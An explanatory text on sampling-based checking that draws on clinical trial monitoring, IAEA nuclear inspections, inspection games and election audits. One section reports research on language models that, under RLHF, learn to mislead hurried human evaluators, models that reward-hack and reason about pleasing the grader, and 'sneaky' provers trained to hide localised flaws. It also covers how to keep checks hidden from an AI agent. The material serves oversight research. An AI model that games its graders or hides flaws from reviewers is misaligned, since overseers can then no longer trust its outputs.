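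Full checking changed few values. Sheetz and colleagues (2014) reviewed 1,168 trials by 53 sponsors and found that verification had corrected a median of 1.1% of the data, according to *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* (Kondo, Kamiyoshihara and colleagues, 2021). The same paper cites Andersen and colleagues, who found error rates of 0.27% with full verification and 0.53% with partial verification in three late-stage trials. At those rates, partial verification would leave about 1,300 more errors than full verification in a trial with 500,000 values.

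The number of corrections may understate the number of errors. When Mealer and colleagues had monitors compare 5,573 values from a trial in acute lung injury with the patients' notes, 10.5% differed. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* gives an average of 976 errors per 10,000 values across 42 publications, mostly about patient registries. Some of these differences may be harmless, and registries may be less carefully kept than trials. But monitors may also overlook errors. A literature review, *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, found no absolute measure of their sensitivity and warns against cutting back on checks without one.

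One way to get such a measure is to have someone repeat the work without seeing the original answers, because a monitor who can see the database value may be too ready to agree with it. In a British trial of prostate cancer treatments, data managers filled in the forms again from the notes of randomly chosen patients (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013, *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*). They used 161 sets of notes and took an average of 51 minutes per patient.

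### What regulators recommend

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on risk-based monitoring in 2013, and the European and Japanese authorities published similar documents that year. Yamada, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring*, summarise this advice as telling sponsors to identify the data and processes that matter most, try to prevent the most likely serious problems, and rely less on source data verification.

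In November 2016 the ICH revised its guideline as E6(R2), which advised sponsors to take a systematic, risk-based approach to monitoring. It also introduced tolerance limits, which a sponsor sets before the trial and which prompt an investigation if crossed. In April 2023 the FDA added questions and answers on how to plan monitoring and follow up on problems. The ICH adopted the current version, E6(R3), in January 2025. It has applied in the European Union since July 2025, and the FDA published it that September. None of these documents fixes a percentage of values to check, so each sponsor has to choose one and justify it.

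Academic researchers, who have less money, had already moved in this direction. In a survey of British trials units in November 2018, 36 of 37 used central monitoring to guide, target or supplement their site visits (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, *Monitoring in practice*, 2020). Von Niederhäusern and colleagues wrote in 2017 that most industry trials still used the traditional approach, with up to 100% verification. Yamada and colleagues still found incomplete adoption in 2024, which they attributed to a lack of evidence and unfamiliarity with the methods.

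### A plan for 500,000 values

Suppose a sponsor runs a trial with 1,000 patients, 25 at each of 40 hospitals, and records 500 values per patient.

Before the first patient joins, the sponsor lists the critical data. Yamada and colleagues used ten items, including informed consent, eligibility, the treatment given, adverse events and the *primary endpoint* (the main outcome the trial measures). These items made up 21% of the values in their trial. If the share is 20% for the sponsor here, it has 100,000 critical values, and monitors check them all.

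The monitor checks the other 400 values per patient for only five randomly chosen patients at each hospital. This adds 80,000 values, for a total of 180,000, or 36% of the database. The table gives the chance that at least one of the five patients is affected by a mistake in the non-critical data.

| Patients affected, out of 25 at the hospital | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
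| 2 | 37% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 25 | 100% |

A recording error that affects every patient, such as entering weight in pounds instead of kilograms, is certain to appear in the sample, but an error in one patient's data has an 80% chance of being missed. Drawing patients separately at each hospital matters because a random sample of 200 from the whole trial would typically leave about one hospital with at most one patient checked.

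In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) tested a lighter check of critical data in which the sponsor sorts hospitals by risk. For trials of intermediate risk, a monitor visits each hospital after its first one or two patients and judges whether it has noticeable problems. Monitors check consent for all patients. They verify the other key data for at least 50% of patients at hospitals with problems and 20% at the rest. They also check all the data for one randomly chosen patient at each hospital, to catch systematic errors.

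Between visits, the sponsor uses *triggers*, or warning signs, to decide which hospitals need more attention. In the three cancer trials that Stenning and colleagues studied, triggers included returning less than 80% of the expected forms, having more than 5% of values missing or under query, and leaving over half of those values unresolved for more than three months. An unusually high or low rate of serious adverse events was also a trigger, since a hospital with few reports may be failing to report them.

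Monitors may also check more data if they find problems on site. In a tuberculosis trial in Mozambique and Tanzania, described in *Study protocol*, the monitor draws three to five random participants per clinic, and draws more if any participant's data raise more than five queries. *Randomized adaptive assessment of post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)*, which describes a trial of treatments for lingering Covid symptoms, allows for more verification and more visits at hospitals with poor data or many protocol violations.

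Because monitors then check more records at hospitals with more errors, a simple average of their findings overstates the error rate, as it did with the flagged claims in the editor's report. To estimate the rate for the whole trial, the sponsor should use only the first five patients at each hospital, or weight the results to correct for the extra checks.

### Comparing hospitals with one another

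A monitor who compares a database value with the notes can't tell whether the notes are right. If a hospital's blood pressure cuff reads ten points too high, the database and the notes agree. They also agree if a nurse skips a measurement and writes an invented number in both. Full verification therefore misses these errors, just as partial verification does.

*Central statistical monitoring* looks for suspicious data by comparing hospitals across the whole database. Suppose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points at most hospitals, but 7 points among the 25 patients at one. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a spread that narrow would occur by chance in about one in 50,000 samples, so the sponsor should ask whether anyone there measured the patients at all. The threshold for flagging a hospital has to be strict, because 40 hospitals and 100 variables make 4,000 comparisons,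 and a one-in-twenty threshold would raise about 200 false alarms.

*Ensuring trial validity by data quality* (2008) argued early on for using this method systematically and putting the money saved on site visits toward larger trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, includes it among the kinds of monitoring with stronger evidence.

Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015), in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, sent a senior monitor to 12 hospitals with high statistical scores and to nine with low scores that local teams thought might have problems. She found problems at 11 of the 12, but at only two of the nine. If the scores were unrelated to the findings, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about once in 460 tries. The result is more impressive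 because local teams already had concerns about the nine. Many of the findings were minor signs of sloppy practice, so the study is not evidence that the scores detect fraud.

Statistical comparisons between hospitals also miss errors that all hospitals share, such as a badly worded question on the form, because no hospital stands out. A hospital with only three patients provides very little data for the comparison.

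The monitors von Niederhäusern and colleagues interviewed feared that partial checking would miss systematic errors because monitors would visit less often. The table above partly addresses this concern, since it shows that checking a few patients is enough to expose a repeated error. But a hospital that starts making a mistake the day after a visit can repeat it until the next one. Central checks help because staff at the sponsor's office can run them every week.

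### Randomised tests of monitoring

In the ADAMON study, Brosteanu and colleagues randomly assigned 213 hospitals in 11 academic trials to either full verification or the risk-adapted plan. Auditors who did not know each hospital's assignment checked the cases of 1,618 patients for major violations of good practice in consent, patient selection, treatment, endpoint assessment and the reporting of serious adverse events.

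They found at least one violation in 64% of patients under full verification and 59% under the lighter plan. After adjusting for differences between the trials, the effect was close to zero. At the favourable end of the confidence interval, full verification would have reduced the share of patients with a violation by 8.2 percentage points. Monitors spent 2.7 times as long on site under full verification.

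Full verification did so little because correcting the database can't undo most violations, such as skipping a blood test before a treatment cycle or ignoring a rule for changing a dose. Brosteanu and colleagues blame many of the violations on overly complicated protocols. They also found no sign that later patients at a hospital had fewer violations than earlier ones, so the monitors' visits did not seem to teach the staff to avoid mistakes.

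The lighter plan did worse on sparse errors. The auditors found 290 serious adverse events that the hospitals had reported late or not at all. Under full verification, 18% of these were still unreported, compared with 31% under the lighter plan. A monitor who reads every patient's notes will come across unreported events that a sample usually misses.

ADAMON also provides a rough estimate of checker sensitivity. Monitors and auditors both checked the consent of 1,402 patients. Monitors had recorded a fault for 432 of them, and the auditors found one for another 76. The monitors caught about 85% of the faulty cases that either group found. Their true sensitivity would be lower if both groups missed some faults, and higher if some of the 76 faults arose after the monitor's visit.

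A second experiment was part of START, an international trial of when to begin HIV treatment. All its sites had central monitoring, and the researchers randomly chose which of them would also get a yearly visit. Huppler Hullsiek, Kagan and colleagues (2014) described this design in *Investigating the Efficacy of Clinical Trial Monitoring Strategies*. The visits uncovered more eligibility and consent violations, and more clinical events that sites had reported over six months late. In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2019) still judged the visits to be of limited value, given their cost and the nature of the problems.

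The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. START found that visits uncover more problems. In ADAMON, independent auditors measured how many problems remained after the monitors had finished, and extra checking hardly changed that number.

Kondo and colleagues mention OPTIMON, a French trial that compared full on-site monitoring with a lighter, risk-adapted plan and could not show that the lighter plan was as good. Klatte, Pauli-Magnus and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, in *Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies*. They identified five comparisons between monitoring strategies and concluded that the evidence was limited in quantity and quality.

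Kondo and colleagues' own study is weaker evidence. In a Japanese diabetes trial with 67 participants at 11 hospitals, monitors switched the hospitals they already knew and rated low-risk from full monthly checks to partial checks every three months. When they later verified everything they had skipped, they found nothing to correct in the critical data. Because the researchers did not assign hospitals at random, this mainly shows that the monitors were good at picking safe hospitals. Kondo and colleagues report a 30% saving in time on site, but the drop from 12.0 to 9.7 hours per patient is only 19%.

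### Whether triggers find the worse hospitals

Stenning and colleagues tested triggers in the TEMPER study. They matched 42 hospitals that had set off triggers with 42 that had low trigger scores, were of similar size and had been in the trial for about as long. Monitors visited both groups, and at 88% of the triggered hospitals and 81% of the others they found a major or critical problem that the trial's office had not known about. The difference was not statistically significant.

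The measure was too crude to show much difference between triggered hospitals and the others. Stenning and colleagues had planned for a 30-point gap, with problems at 70% of triggered hospitals and 40% of the others. Because 81% of the others had problems, the gap could have been at most 19 points, even with perfect triggers.

About half of the findings concerned *re-consent*, in which patients sign a new form after an update to the safety information. A review committee that did not know which visits were triggered had recommended a second analysis without the re-consent findings, and in that analysis the figures were 86% for triggered visits and 60% for untriggered ones. Triggered visits found critical problems at 36% of hospitals and untriggered visits at 19%, although this difference could be due to chance. At those rates, a sponsor would need about three triggered visits or five untriggered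 ones to find a hospital with a critical problem.

The monitors knew which visits were triggered, brought more staff to them and checked more consent forms there, which may have widened the gaps between triggered and control visits. Of the individual triggers, only slow answers to queries, protocol deviations and a general feeling of concern had a modest link to what the monitors found. Recruiting many patients and returning forms late, both common triggers, had no clear link. The triggers came from current practice instead of evidence, according to *Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites*, so better ones may exist.

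Until someone finds better triggers, sponsors can use the existing ones to add checks but should not use them to exempt hospitals from checks. Stenning and colleagues found too many problems at untriggered hospitals to recommend skipping visits there. For this reason, the plan above checks five random patients at every hospital, whatever its score.

### Errors that leave the result standing

Critics of full verification argue that most of the errors it finds do not affect the trial's result. In the study by von Niederhäusern and colleagues, monitors at a Swiss hospital recorded 2,961 findings in 43 studies, and only three changed a value related to an endpoint. Nearly all the rest concerned paperwork or patients' rights, such as a wrongly dated consent form.

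The I-SPY COVID trial provides the most detailed test. It tried 11 drugs on 1,111 severely ill patients, without source data verification because monitors couldn't travel during the pandemic. Staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, and committees reviewed the data centrally. After the trial's arms closed, a government funder asked for verification. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors checked 340,532 values from 333 patients and corrected 1,234, or 0.36%. The corrections changed the recorded day of recovery for nine patients, by a median of two days, and added two previously unrecorded adverse events, but didn't change the conclusions about any drug.

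Source verification led to nine changes to outcome data, and routine central review and the hospitals' own work led to another 16 in the same months.

This was a mild test, though. Ten of the drugs had failed to show the large benefit the trial was designed to detect, and testing of the eleventh had stopped early for practical reasons. A few corrected dates were unlikely to turn a failure into a success. The same corrections would have been a harder test for a drug that had only just succeeded. The hospitals and monitors also chose which patients to check, so the 0.36% can't be generalized to the rest of the trial.

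Abbasi and colleagues estimated that the verification took 61,073 hours and cost \$6.1 million, or almost \$5,000 per correction. Comparing the values probably took little of that time. Mealer and colleagues' monitors took about 0.4 minutes per value on site, and at that speed 340,532 values would take about 2,200 hours. Abbasi and colleagues say that travel, meetings, queries and reports took some of the time. If most of the cost comes from work like this, checking half as many values on the same number of visits will save much less than half the money.

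Simple arithmetic shows why scattered errors do so little. Suppose a trial records whether each patient died, and a share $e$ of these outcomes is wrong at random, regardless of treatment. If the true death rates in the two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the recorded difference is

$$(1-2e)(p_1-p_2).$$

If two trial arms have death rates of 30% and 22%, errors in 1% of outcomes shrink the difference from 8 points to 7.8, and errors in 10% shrink it to 6.4. The trial's conclusion is a *robust outcome*, meaning it stays the same unless more than a certain share of the units are wrong.

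Errors that favour one treatment are far more dangerous. Suppose each group has 500 patients, the drug does nothing, and 150 patients die in each group. If staff record 28 of the deaths in the drug group as survivals, only 2.8% of all outcomes are wrong, but the drug appears to work at the usual 5% significance level. Randomisation gives some protection, because a careless hospital usually treats patients from both groups and makes the same mistakes with each. This protection is weaker when staff know who is getting the drug. Sponsors therefore have good reason to verify the primary endpoint in full, even though most corrections to it won't matter, and to compare error rates between the treatment groups.

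The argument also applies only to the trial's result. A patient who joined without valid consent has been wronged whether or not that result is correct, and an unreported adverse event may be the first sign of a danger to others.

### What carries over to long outputs

The engineer with the 200-step record can borrow the idea of a list of critical items. Before the agent starts, she decides to read every command that deletes or overwrites data. If there are 12, she has eight of her 20 checks left for a random sample of the other 188 steps. She is then certain to see a wrong deletion, but her chance of seeing an error elsewhere falls from 10% to 4%. Like a grader's flags, the list helps if the critical error is more likely than an ordinary step to be on it. She has to write the list before the run because the agent's account of its work may influence what she considers critical.

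She can also compare the agent's batches of customer records with one another, as sponsors compare hospitals. Suppose 20% of customers never gave a phone number, but every record in one batch of 50 includes one. Chance would produce such a batch about once in 70,000, so the agent probably filled in the blanks itself. She can find this with one query across all 10,000 records, without reading any of them.

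The comparison with clinical trials is less useful for a report or proof that a single model wrote. Forty hospitals have different staff, so a bad habit at one of them stands out against the others, but if a model has misunderstood the question, every section may contain the same mistake. An editor can check a claim against the document it cites, but a step in an argument often has no source to check against, so she has to judge whether it follows.

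A trial's result can withstand a low error rate that would make a long proof unreliable. In I-SPY COVID, monitors found errors in 0.36% of the values they checked, and these errors changed none of the trial's conclusions. If steps failed independently at the same rate, a proof with 200 necessary steps would have slightly less than an even chance of being valid.

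## Nuclear safeguards inspections and flaws hidden on purpose

Most errors in a clinical trial are accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, has to plan its inspections for an operator who removed some material and chose which containers to take it from. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls such removal *diversion*. The agency also wants its inspections to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, an effect the glossary describes as "essentially non-quantifiable".

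A random sample works whichever containers the diverter chose. But to set the sample size using the formula for the chance of missing every affected container, the inspector needs to know how many are affected, and the diverter won't tell her.

### From a goal quantity to a sample size

The IAEA bases this number on how much missing material would matter. For plutonium that amount, called a *significant quantity*, is 8 kg, roughly what a country might be able to build a bomb from. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes the agency's measure as the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to add up to a significant quantity.

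Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. An operator who wants 8 kg must empty at least eight cans, and emptying more would make detection more likely, so the inspector plans for eight. By the miss formula, she must check 62 cans for a 95% chance of finding at least one empty one.

The IAEA uses an approximation. If each item holds $x$ kg, the goal quantity is $M$ kg and the acceptable chance of missing the diversion is $\beta$, the sample is

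$$n \approx N\left(1-\beta^{x/M}\right),$$

which gives 62.5 here, hence 63 cans. Krieger and Burr found that the exact calculation needs the same number of samples or up to three fewer in all cases relevant to safeguards. This is worth having when each sample is expensive.

The approximation also works for cans of different sizes. If an inspector checks each can holding $x$ kg with probability $1-\beta^{x/M}$, emptying that can goes undetected with probability $\beta^{x/M}$. When the operator empties several cans, these probabilities multiply, so his overall chance of escaping detection is $\beta$ raised to the power (total taken)/$M$. For 8 kg that is 5%, whether he empties four 2 kg cans, each checked with probability 53%, or 16 half-kilogram cans, each checked with probability 17%. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) showed how to reduce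 some of the IAEA's samples while keeping the detection probability dependent only on the total amount falsified, not on how the operator spreads it.

The calculation covers only the cans that the operator has declared, so sampling them cannot reveal a secret store. Sampling the steps of a proof cannot reveal a missing case for the same reason. In the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some countries, the IAEA became better able to check whether declarations were complete. One of its methods is to swab surfaces for traces of material.

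### Large, partial and small defects

The operator could take half the plutonium from 16 cans, or 5% from 160, instead of emptying any. A simple radiation check will detect an empty can but may miss one that is half full, and only a precise measurement will detect a 5% loss.

Suppose a quick check catches any can that has lost more than half its contents, and a better instrument catches any loss above 5%. An operator who knows this will take as much as possible from each can without being caught by the instrument he fears most. The inspector therefore sizes each sample for the largest loss that the less sensitive instrument would miss.

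| Missing from each can | Cans affected | Measurement needed | Sample, IAEA formula | Sample, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8 | Quick radiation check | 63 | 62 |
| Half | 16 | Instrument that estimates the amount | 35 | 33 |
| 5% | 160 | Laboratory analysis | 4 | 2 |

Detecting small defects takes the most precise measurement but the smallest sample, because an operator who removes only a little from each can has to tamper with most of the store to collect 8 kg. If he takes less than 4% from each, he can't reach 8 kg even by tampering with every can. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training presentation, covers the three types of measurement and how to combine several methods in one plan.

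Inspectors use different instruments for different materials. The IAEA's glossary lists a scanner for spent reactor fuel that can detect the removal of a single fuel pin, a partial defect, and an on-site method of measuring uranium that is precise enough to detect small defects. Inspectors also compare their measurements with the operator's. According to *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016), the agency uses these paired measurements and the facility's estimates of unaccounted material to watch for diversion.

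A reviewer of text could copy the arrangement by skimming many units, reading some carefully and giving a few to an expert. But the small expert sample works for plutonium only because small thefts don't matter unless there are many of them. A single subtle mistake in a database query can ruin the engineer's migration, and an expert who examines four of her 200 steps has a 2% chance of seeing it.

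### The inspection game

Unlike the cans in the store, the parts of a report are not interchangeable. An inspector should expect a hider to prefer the places where a flaw gains him the most. An *inspection game* is a mathematical model of this contest. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) assumes that any violation is strategic and describes the aim as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that makes the other side obey the rules. Researchers first studied these games for arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

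Suppose the editor receives a five-section report from a supplier who may have put one false claim in it. The sections have stakes of 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2, which measure what the supplier gains if the false claim goes undetected there. The editor can check two sections and recognises a false claim when she reads it. A supplier who is caught gains nothing.

If she always checks the two sections with the highest stakes, the 8 and one of the 4s, the supplier puts the claim in the other 4 and gains 4 every time. Any other fixed pattern has the same weakness, including a rotation that he can work out. If she picks two sections uniformly at random, each has a 40% chance of being checked, so he puts the claim in the first section and gains $8\cdot 0.6 = 4.8$ on average. This is worse for her than always checking the two sections with the highest stakes.

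Her best plan is to make every section equally unattractive. If she checks section $i$ with probability $p_i$ and its stake is $s_i$, the supplier's expected gain there is $s_i(1-p_i)$. Setting this to the same value $v$ everywhere gives $p_i = 1 - v/s_i$. The five probabilities must add up to two checks:

$$5 - v\left(\tfrac18+\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right) = 2,$$

so $v = 3/1.625 \approx 1.85$.

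| Section | Stake | Chance that the editor checks it | Supplier's expected gain | How often a clever supplier uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.77 | 1.85 | 8% |
| B | 4 | 0.54 | 1.85 | 15% |
| C | 4 | 0.54 | 1.85 | 15% |
| D | 2 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 31% |
| E | 2 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 31% |

She can't push the figure any lower, because the supplier can choose sections with the frequencies in the last column. Each section she leaves unchecked is then worth 0.615 to him on average (for A, about 8% of 8). She always leaves three unchecked, so he expects 1.85 whichever two she picks. He chooses the least valuable sections most often, so an editor who checks only where a flaw would do most damage will usually miss him.

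She can make the draw by picking one card at random from the 13 of one suit. She checks sections A and B if it is an ace, 2, 3 or 4, A and C if it is a 5 to 10, B and C if it is the jack, B and D if it is the queen, and B and E if it is the king. Section A comes up on ten of the 13 cards, B and C on seven each, and D and E on one each, which are exactly the probabilities in the table.

The cap of 1.85 holds only for a single false claim. If the supplier puts one in each of B, D and E, he goes undetected whenever the editor checks A and C, which happens six times in 13, and he gains $8\cdot 6/13 \approx 3.7$ on average. This is still less than the 4.8 he could get under uniform sampling, but an editor who expects several flaws has to treat each combination of sections as a separate option for the supplier.

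### Announcing the plan and punishing violations

The supplier gains nothing from knowing the editor's probabilities, because every section is worth the same to him. So she can publish them, as long as he doesn't learn which card she drew. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call it *leadership* when the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

A commitment to checking matters most when the inspector wants to prevent violations altogether. If the supplier always complied, she would have no reason to spend time checking, but once she stopped, he would have a reason to cheat. A binding commitment to keep checking removes that reason.

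Now suppose that a caught supplier loses $F$, for example through a fine or a lost contract. His expected gain from section $i$ is $s_i(1-p_i) - Fp_i$, so cheating there doesn't pay if

$$p_i \ge \frac{s_i}{s_i+F}.$$

Adding this up over the five sections gives the number of checks needed to deter him in all of them. Two checks are enough if $F$ is at least about 5.4. The editor then has to check D and E about 27% of the time instead of 8%. With only one check, $F$ has to be just over 15. If she checks a section one time in ten, the penalty must be at least nine times the stake, and if she checks it one time in 100, at least 99 times.

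### Models trained on the verdicts of hurried evaluators

Training can hide a language model's flaws even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the model is adjusted until that program scores it highly. Flaws that evaluators notice lower the score, but flaws they overlook don't. Training may therefore remove the noticeable flaws and leave the others, which lowers the checker sensitivity of whoever reads the outputs next. Checking segments at random keeps a hider from placing flaws where the checker won't look, but it doesn't help her recognise them.

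Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about long texts and on programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, the share of outputs they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three set-ups, although the models had hardly become more accurate.

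The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong outputs, with the share rising from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Their sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs they caught, fell from 59% to 35% and from 70% to 52%. If one of 200 answers is wrong and a person checks 20 at random, the first drop would lower her chance of catching it from 5.9% to 3.5%. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples may be fooled in the same way.

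Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original experiment's code. The code cut the texts so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The program that scored the answers was not given the texts, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as the score rose, disappeared. With the newer model and the shortened texts, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the score rose.

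Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that the evaluators' lower sensitivity was an artefact. In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, the original team says that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that it withheld the texts from the scoring program because a person with little time can't check a long source either. Chandna and colleagues accept that the general risk is plausible but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

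Across the two experiments, training made answers more accurate when the scorer had better means of telling right answers from wrong ones, but made them more persuasive or did little when the scorer couldn't tell. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on the true answers misled people far less often. An organisation that feeds its reviewers' verdicts back into training should therefore worry most about outputs its reviewers can't verify in the time they have.

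Evidence from larger models is more indirect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a frontier-scale model on 80 tasks known to allow *reward hacking*, meaning that a model could score well without doing what the task intended. The model later misbehaved in situations very different from the training tasks, and researchers flagged reasoning about pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes. Because they chose flawed tasks deliberately, the result shows that bad grading can cause this behavior but not how often ordinary training does.

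### Training models to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used school maths problems with known answers. When they trained a model only to get answers right, its solutions became harder for contractors to judge in 45 seconds each, and some of the later ones were almost unreadable.

Researchers trained a large model, the *prover*, against a much smaller one, the *verifier*, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover was rewarded in a helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a second role for wrong solutions that did. After several rounds the verifier was harder to fool, and contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately than in earlier rounds, even though no person had taken part in the training.

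The set-up is an inspection game in which the verifier moves first. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when some prover is always right and convincing and no wrong solution can fool the verifier. Their real models only approximated this, and the researchers tested the verifiers against a limited set of attacks. The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but failed when the two models were equal in size.

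The flaws in the deceptive solutions also became more localised, with most of each solution sound and a single portion wrong. Random checking is worst at catching this kind of sparse, critical error. In a pilot study, contractors also got worse at spotting these solutions as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues say the study may have been flawed.

Training a model to give checkable answers reduced its accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that about 60% of its answers were right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They propose leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form with the same answer. On 1,024 problems, the translator kept the solver's accuracy (56.9% compared with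 57.0%), while their version of the older method reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

A rewritten solution can also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. This is harmless if the reader only needs a valid argument, but she can learn little from such a solution about how the solver works.

Human readers remain the weak point of these schemes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, while a person may make mistakes even on a check they have been told to do.

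### Rules for checking an output that may hide a flaw

Nuclear inspectors use seals to "freeze" material they haven't yet verified, so that an operator can't refill an empty can after learning that it is in the sample, or show the same can twice. The engineer did the same for her log by saving a copy before drawing any steps. She should also fix the length, because an author can make a flaw harder to find by adding true claims around it.

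The random selection of parts to check must stay secret until the output is final. The IAEA similarly carries out random inspections at short notice, which leave the operator little time to prepare. With an AI agent, the list of sampled steps, and the code and seed that generate it, must be kept out of files the agent can read. Models in training can also learn a checking pattern that nobody announced. If reviewers always read the opening and the conclusion, training on thousands of scored examples will favour outputs whose flaws are in the middle.

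Every unit should have some chance of being checked, even when the calculation gives it none. If sections D and E had stakes of 1 instead of 2, the best plan would never check them and would cap the supplier's gain at 1.6. But the stakes are the editor's guesses, and a supplier who knows that she has underrated D can hide a serious flaw there without risk. Giving D and E a 10% chance each raises the cap only to 1.92. If the supplier then hides a flaw in D in every report, the editor has an 88% chance of catching him at least once in 20 reports.

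The penalty should grow as checks become rarer and as the checker misses more of the flaws in what she reads. For a report, the penalty could be to reject the whole report when one sampled claim is false, and to check the supplier's next reports in full. If she reads a tenth of the units and recognises half of the flaws in them, the penalty has to be 19 times the stake, compared with nine times if she recognised every flaw. No penalty deters a kind of flaw that she never recognises, and in training a heavy penalty may favour such flaws over those she catches. She should therefore have someone without a time limit recheck a random few of the units she passed, and treat any flaw found there as evidence about how much she misses as well as about the output.

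## Election audits that certify a result from a sample of ballots

Nuclear inspectors base their samples on the amount of missing plutonium that would matter. The equivalent in an election is the number of miscounted votes that would make the wrong candidate win, which officials can calculate exactly. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw paper ballots at random and have people read them. They stop once the sample would have been unlikely if the reported winner had lost. If the evidence never becomes that strong, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machines' result.

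The *risk limit* is the largest chance that officials will stop without a full hand count if the reported winner lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, warn that it is not the chance that the final result is wrong. At a 5% limit, the audit has at most a 5% chance of leaving a wrong result in place. It never overturns a correct result if the hand count is accurate, because only a full hand count can change the result.

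### From the margin to a sample size

Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the machines report 52,500 votes for Alice and 47,500 for Bob, a lead of 5,000. Correcting one misread ballot reduces Alice's lead by at most two votes, which happens when a machine recorded a vote for Bob as a vote for Alice. So if Alice did not really win, the machines must have misread at least 2,500 ballots, or 2.5%. In that case, the probability that $n$ random ballots all match the machine record is at most $0.975^n$, which is below 5% when $n$ is 119 or more.

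The auditors would have to check 95,000 ballots to have a 95% chance of finding a single misread one. They need to check only 119 because they are testing whether Alice won, not whether the count is exact, and she would still have won with up to 2,499 misreadings.

In practice, auditors use a slightly larger sample:

$$n \approx \frac{2\gamma\,\ln(1/\alpha)}{m},$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk limit, $m$ is the margin in votes divided by the number of ballots, and $\gamma = 1.03905$ is a small safety factor. For a 5% limit this comes to about $6.2/m$, or 124 ballots for Alice's election. Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% limit is $4.8/m$, which the same formula gives. (They also mention $6.2/m$, but as the sample that leaves room for one small error at a 10% limit. The two figures agree by coincidence.) *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes, puts the sample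 at 125 for a 5% margin and a 5% limit, allowing for a few small errors.

| Alice's margin, out of 100,000 ballots | Misread ballots that could produce a tie | Matching ballots needed, 10% limit | Matching ballots needed, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 24 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 96 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 480 | 620 |
| 200 | 100 | 2,400 | 3,100 |

A 5% margin among ten million ballots also requires a sample of 124 ballots, but halving the margin doubles the sample. If Alice leads by two votes, one misread ballot could mean the race is actually tied, so the auditors may as well count every ballot.

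### A comparison audit step by step

1. Officials confirm that they have kept the paper ballots secure. They prepare a *manifest*, a list of the batches and the number of ballots in each, and check its total against the election results.
2. They publish the machines' reading of every ballot and check that these readings add up to the reported totals.
3. People roll dice in public to produce a random number. A published program turns it into a list of ballots to check. Any observer can run the program and get the same list, but nobody could have known the list before the roll.
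4. Officials fetch the listed ballots, read them and compare each one with the machines' reading.
5. They update a measure of risk, $P$, and stop if it is at or below the limit. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and in the end they count them all.

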